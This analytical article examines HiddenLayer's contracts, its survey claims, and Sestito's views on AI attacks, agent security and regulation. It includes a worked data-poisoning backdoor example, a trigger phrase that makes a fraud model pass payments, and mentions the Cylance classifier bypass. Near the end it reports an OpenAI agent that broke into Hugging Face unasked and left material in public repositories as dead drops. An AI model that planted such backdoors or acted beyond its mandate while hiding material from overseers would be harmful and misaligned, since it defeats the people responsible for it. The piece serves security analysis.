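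SHIELD is a Missile Defense Agency contract connected with Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. The agency approves a pool of companies, which can then compete for individual orders. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Dec. 2, 2025* (2025), the agency had received 2,463 offers and would commit no money until it placed orders. It made 1,014 awards that day and 1,086 on 18 December. HiddenLayer announced its place in the pool on 23 December. The agency made another 340 awards in January 2026, according to the official notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*.

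That makes 2,440 awards, or about 99% of the offers. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Rejected Few Golden Dome Bidders in Making 2,400 Awards* (2026) put the number of companies at 2,374, counting related businesses as one. Sestito said the award reflected the Defense Department's recognition that securing AI systems "is now mission-critical". The award is hardly evidence of that, since nearly every bidder received one, though the department may well believe it. HiddenLayer does have a suitable product, a version of its platform that runs on classified networks with no outside connection. The company announced its place in the pool but did not report an order.

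In June 2026, HiddenLayer (2026) said it had also achieved "Awardable" status in the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a Pentagon catalogue meant to speed up purchases of AI. This status also makes a sale easier, but it does not mean that one has taken place.

Prometheus is a project led by Idaho National Laboratory to speed up the design, licensing and operation of nuclear reactors with AI. The Energy Department selected it on 22 July 2026 for $60 million over three years. The laboratory described a collaboration of 32 partners and said the money was subject to appropriations (*Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy*, 2026). The department said that selection did not commit it to provide funding and that it could still withdraw during negotiations (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026).

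When HiddenLayer (2026) announced its part in August, it said it would contribute expertise in securing AI systems and gave no sum for itself. It may even be putting money in rather than receiving it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* lists HiddenLayer as a partner and says that the project's industry consortium has committed more than $200 million in cash, software, computers and other support. The laboratory does not break this down by company. If HiddenLayer's share consists of staff time or free software, the project could cost it money in the short term, though it might lead to sales in the nuclear industry.

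### Leadership in 2026

Sestito is still CEO, according to HiddenLayer's 2026 announcements. He may also still chair the board. The company's website lists him as chairman, but its leadership entries date from 2022, and the announcements call him only CEO and co-founder.

The same page still lists Burns as chief scientist. Ballard's current role is less certain. The company's main 2026 announcements quote neither of them.

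The top sales job has changed hands more often. Maines was still chief revenue officer at the time of the 2024 Air Force contract. Chelsea Strong later held the post, and HiddenLayer appointed Mike Gesnaldo to it on 12 August 2026, three weeks before the Series B. In 2023 Sestito had staffed the company with former colleagues, including Maines. Gesnaldo came from outside that group and had more than 20 years of experience in sales and related work at security companies including CrowdStrike, Tanium and Dazz.

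## What Sestito has said about attacks on AI, and how it has held up

In two podcast interviews in April 2023, Sestito said that attacks on AI models were already common. The host of Genealogy of Cybersecurity had heard little about them and asked whether MITRE was "jumping the gun" by cataloguing them in ATLAS. Sestito replied that the attacks were "pretty widespread at this point" and gave two reasons why so few people knew about them.

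His first reason was that these attacks are covert. Ransomware victims know they've been attacked because they get a note and can't open their files. Sestito compared attacks on models to the rootkits of the early 2000s, which hid an intruder's presence, so a company found them only if it went looking. His second reason was that US rules, he said, specified what companies had to report when someone took data from a network or database, but not when someone inferred the same data from a model's answers. He thought the UK was slightly ahead.

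Sestito also argued that attacking a model no longer took much skill. HiddenLayer had counted 26 free, automated attack tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and he compared them to Metasploit, a toolkit that had reduced many conventional attacks to choosing from a menu. On Sales Bluebird, he put the number at over 30 and said he thought models were now "the easiest route into an organization".

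Free tools show that an attack is possible, but not how often criminals use it, since researchers and security testers download the same tools. The argument from silence has a similar weakness, because there would also be few reports if attacks were rare. Sestito did offer some direct evidence, saying that HiddenLayer was helping unnamed organisations that had already been attacked and that its researchers had found more than 500 compromised models online. Those models suggest that people were trying to attack companies this way, but not how many companies were affected. Asking many companies in confidence would give a better measure of how common attacks are.

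### What the surveys found

HiddenLayer has published such a survey every year since 2024. In the first, HiddenLayer (2024) reported that 77% of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the past year. Commenting on the results, Sestito called AI "the most vulnerable technology ever to be deployed in production systems", according to BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*. A count of AI breaches can't support that claim, because it doesn't compare AI with other technologies.

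For the 2025 edition, HiddenLayer surveyed 250 IT leaders, and 74% said they definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024. The company called this a rise from 67%, but a year earlier it had published a figure of 77%. The 67% figure may count only companies that were certain. Even a rise from 67% to 74% would be weak evidence of a trend, since two random samples of 250 can differ by about eight points by chance.

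In the third survey, HiddenLayer (2026) again questioned 250 IT and security leaders, although HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), a web page about the same report, mentions "500+ security professionals". In the announcement, the company does not say how it chose respondents or defined a breach. The company reported that "over a third (31%)" did not know whether they had had an AI breach in the past 12 months, though 31% is slightly under a third. It also reported that 53% had withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash, while 85% supported mandatory disclosure.

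These answers fit Sestito's explanation for the silence. Many companies can't tell whether they have had a breach, and many that can tell keep quiet. But HiddenLayer sells protection against these breaches and gains from high numbers, so outside surveys are a better guide to how common the attacks are.

The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025 and found that 32% had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. The lowest figure comes from IBM's *13% of Organizations Reported Breaches of AI Models or Applications* (2025). IBM's venture arm invested in HiddenLayer in 2023, so IBM had no obvious reason to understate the problem.

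| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 2024 | Identified breaches of their AI in the past year | 77% |
| HiddenLayer, 2025 | Definitely knew of an AI breach in 2024 | 74% |
| Gartner, 2025 | An attack on an AI application through its prompt | 32% |
| IBM, 2025 | A breach of an AI model or application | 13% |

The surveys asked different questions, which explains part of the spread. Gartner asked about attacks, which can fail, so its figure should be higher than a count of breaches, yet it is less than half of HiddenLayer's. IBM's 13% comes from its yearly study of data breaches. If all the respondents had suffered some kind of breach, the share among companies in general would be lower.

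Even the lowest figure means attacks on AI were a real problem by 2025, but none of the surveys can show that they were widespread in April 2023. "The easiest route into an organization" also looks like an exaggeration. In Gartner's survey, 62% of organisations had faced a deepfake attack, in which criminals use faked audio or video to deceive people or automated checks. That is nearly twice the share that reported attacks through a prompt.

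The rules that Sestito complained about in 2023 have been slow to settle. In April 2026, the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* treated regulating AI security as work still to be done.

### The forecast about security buyers

Sestito also predicted on Sales Bluebird that "a year from now" CISOs, the executives responsible for their organisations' security, would buy protection for AI like any other security product. He based this on cloud computing, where software teams first chose services for themselves and securing those services then quickly became part of the CISO's budget. He expected data scientists to hand over AI security in the same way.

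The year ended in April 2024, a month after HiddenLayer's first survey came out. According to BetaNews, 94% of the IT leaders in that survey had set aside money to secure their AI in 2024, but 92% were still working on a comprehensive plan. Only 14% said their companies were planning and testing for attacks on their models. So companies had started to budget for AI security, but few were buying it routinely.

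HiddenLayer's recurring revenue grew tenfold in the year before September 2026, and new customers accounted for more than 90% of that growth, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Most of the company's business therefore comes from buyers who signed at least a year after Sestito's deadline.

HiddenLayer's sales alone don't show whether the AI security market is growing, since a company can grow by beating its rivals or shrink while they prosper. Alspach (2026) listed HiddenLayer with nine rivals in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* and described "surging demand" across the field.

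Gartner (2026) estimated that organisations would spend $2.84 billion on securing AI in 2026, up 83% in a year, which implies about $1.55 billion in 2025. It expects $4.78 billion in 2027. AI application security, the category closest to HiddenLayer's business, accounts for $508 million of the 2026 total. Nearly half of the total falls under "Other Securing AI", so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

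For comparison, Gartner (2025) had forecast $240 billion of spending on all information security in 2026, and Software Strategies Blog reports a newer Gartner forecast of $247.5 billion. AI accounts for a little over 1% of either figure. This alone doesn't refute Sestito, because a routine purchase can still be a small part of the budget. The stronger evidence against him is HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, in which 73% of respondents reported internal conflict over who owned AI security controls. Sestito correctly predicted the direction of the change but expected it at least two years too early.

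Gartner's estimate also casts doubt on HiddenLayer's survey sample. The 2026 announcement says that "more than 40%" of organisations gave AI security less than 10% of their budget, which leaves up to 60% that gave it 10% or more. If this means the security budget and these companies were typical, AI security would have made up around 6% of all security spending in 2025, or about $13 billion. Gartner's figures imply about an eighth of that. HiddenLayer's respondents were probably much more concerned about AI than most companies, or they counted staff and general security tools that Gartner leaves out.

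### Who should be responsible for security

In both 2023 interviews, Sestito said that data scientists should not have to worry about security, a view he called a "core belief" at HiddenLayer. He said they should be free to build things and solve problems, and that security staff should be able to protect the results without becoming data scientists. HiddenLayer designed its software around this division. Its alerts use ATLAS terms so that security staff and data scientists can look up the same attack.

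Sestito was also sceptical of making models themselves harder to attack. He told Genealogy of Cybersecurity that this approach was "highly invasive", made models more expensive and needed a different solution for each use. In *Stay Ahead or Fall Behind*, a later interview on the Information Security Forum's ISF Podcast, he argued that AI changed too fast for companies without a dedicated security team to harden their models. HiddenLayer benefits if customers agree, because its monitoring sits outside the model.

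The division makes sense for daily monitoring, since a bank's fraud modellers shouldn't have to read alerts all night. But the people who build a model make some security decisions when they choose the training data, the features and any ready-made model they start from. After the 2019 bypass, Cylance had to rework the model itself to repair its product, which no security team could have done without the data scientists.

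HiddenLayer's practice is closer to shared responsibility than Sestito's slogan is. In the same interviews, he said the company trained data scientists in the security implications of their work and was developing a tool to warn them when a design choice left a model open to a particular attack. HiddenLayer later advised companies to scan every incoming model before use and to have their AI, security and legal teams work together.

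Sestito told Sales Bluebird that a company's most likely AI attack would begin when a data scientist, "not concerned with security, nor should they have to be", downloaded a compromised model. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, malware in public model and code repositories was indeed the most cited source of AI breaches, at 35%, and 93% of respondents still relied on such repositories. Scanners can catch many bad files, but only if data scientists use them on what they download.

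### Data poisoning

Sestito discussed data poisoning at length on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, some time after the Series A of September 2023. According to the host's programme notes for *Securing AI systems against adversarial attacks*, he explained why it is "one of the most urgent threats facing humanity", though that wording may be stronger than his own.

Some attackers plant harmful examples in training data to make a model worse in general, while others do it to create a backdoor with a trigger they choose.

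Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on a million past payments, including 200 small, honest ones that an attacker made with the same odd phrase in the reference field. The bank labels all 200 harmless. They make up only 0.02% of the training data, but no other payment contains the phrase, so the model may learn that the phrase means a payment is safe. The attacker can then add it to a fraudulent payment. Doubling the training data to two million payments would cut the attacker's share to 0.01%, but every payment with the phrase would still be labeled harmless, so the extra data might not weaken the backdoor at all.

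The bank would struggle to notice, because its usual accuracy tests contain ordinary payments without the phrase, and the model handles those correctly. The game text in the 2019 bypass worked in much the same way once the attackers had found it, except that Cylance had apparently created the weakness by accident.

HiddenLayer says on its 2026 report page that "very small amounts of poisoned data" can compromise a model, including in healthcare. The bank example shows how that could happen, but the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the model and on how its developers filter their data. An attacker also has to get the examples into the training set, which is easy if the developers collect text from the open web and much harder if they use their own checked records.

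Other methods are more prominent than poisoning in the available figures on actual attacks. The leading source of breaches in HiddenLayer's survey was malware in a downloaded file, which differs from poisoning because it need not change what the model has learned. Gartner expects that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. Poisoning may be undercounted because it is so hard to see, and one poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it. It is therefore a serious risk to plan for, but ranking it among the most urgent threats to humanity would need evidence of much greater harm than these sources report.

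### Protecting agents while they run

By 2025 Sestito was talking mostly about agents. He told the ISF Podcast that companies were giving them "a lot of autonomy" to handle data and carry out transactions while removing the people who used to check each step. He said every CISO would need to be able to state what agents were allowed to do. In March 2026, according to HiddenLayer, he added that agents with more authority can do more damage if someone compromises them, but that security had to improve "without limiting the very autonomy that makes these systems valuable".

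In its September 2026 funding announcement, HiddenLayer drew the broader conclusion that AI "cannot be made trustworthy through design-time principles alone" and that trust has to be "continuously tested and proven at runtime". These words are not part of Sestito's quoted statement, but they agree with his case for monitoring agents that can act in seconds.

The argument is sound but incomplete. No test before release can cover every later attack, but attackers can evade runtime detectors too, just as Skylight Cyber's researchers evaded Cylance's classifier in 2019.

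It is less clear that companies should protect an agent's autonomy and rely on monitoring to contain the damage. An agent that can't open the payroll database can't leak it, whatever instructions an attacker slips in, and what the agent may open is a design choice. IBM reported that 97% of organisations with AI breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. Without a matching figure for organisations without breaches, this doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, but it suggests that many companies had skipped a basic precaution. Sestito's remark that CISOs must say what agents may do also supports limiting them.

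### Regulation and loss of control

Sestito's views on regulation have changed in emphasis. In 2023 he wanted disclosure rules extended to cover information taken from models, and said HiddenLayer was working with agencies on this. On a later podcast he discussed what "smarter, more adaptive" AI regulation would look like, according to CyberScoop's *Are enterprises having the right AI security conversations?* In a 2026 interview with the ZeroSum Podcast, he called for "technology policy instead of AI policy", according to HiddenLayer's summary.

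The positions are compatible, since a general law on breaches could also cover models. But Sestito's argument that AI does not need its own laws is in slight tension with HiddenLayer's sales pitch that AI differs enough from other software to need its own security products.

In the ZeroSum interview, Sestito also discussed loss of control, the danger that AI systems will act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. He argued that bad people, and companies that use AI without controls, were a bigger threat than a model "deciding to go rogue". He compared AI to a programming language, saying "it wouldn't be Python's fault" if bad code fired a missile.

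Sestito had good evidence for his claim about people with bad motives: "Every single person with a bad motivation is now a capable hacker." The security writer Bruce Schneier had made a similar point in July in Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), which argues that hacking once required skill, that ready-made tools then let unskilled people do it, and that most current AI systems can carry out attacks automatically. The same month, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described JadePuffer, an attack in which one hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware operation, including the negotiation with the victim. Another lone hacker did weeks of work in 72 hours. But "every single person" goes too far, because Axios also reported that hackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, which suggests that experience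 still helps.

The part about rogue models is harder to defend. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Schuett (2026) called the intrusion accidental in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*. The Center for Internet Security's *Delineating AI Security and Cybersecurity* cites a news headline, presumably about the same event, that says OpenAI's technology "acted on its own". According to HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub*, the company's researchers analysed more than 500 files and other traces that the agent had left in public repositories, which it used as dead drops (places to leave material for later collection).

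Sestito could reply that this was careless deployment, the second of his two worries, and that OpenAI should have contained its agent better. That may be true, but the agent still took steps that nobody had asked for, whereas Python runs the instructions a programmer wrote. Four months before the intrusion, Krueger (2026) had taken the opposite view to Sestito's in *Rogue AI is already here*.

The disagreement affects what a security product has to detect. If an agent chose a harmful action itself, a tool that searches for an attacker's hidden instructions would find none, but one that monitors agents' actions, as HiddenLayer says its newer products can, might still catch it.
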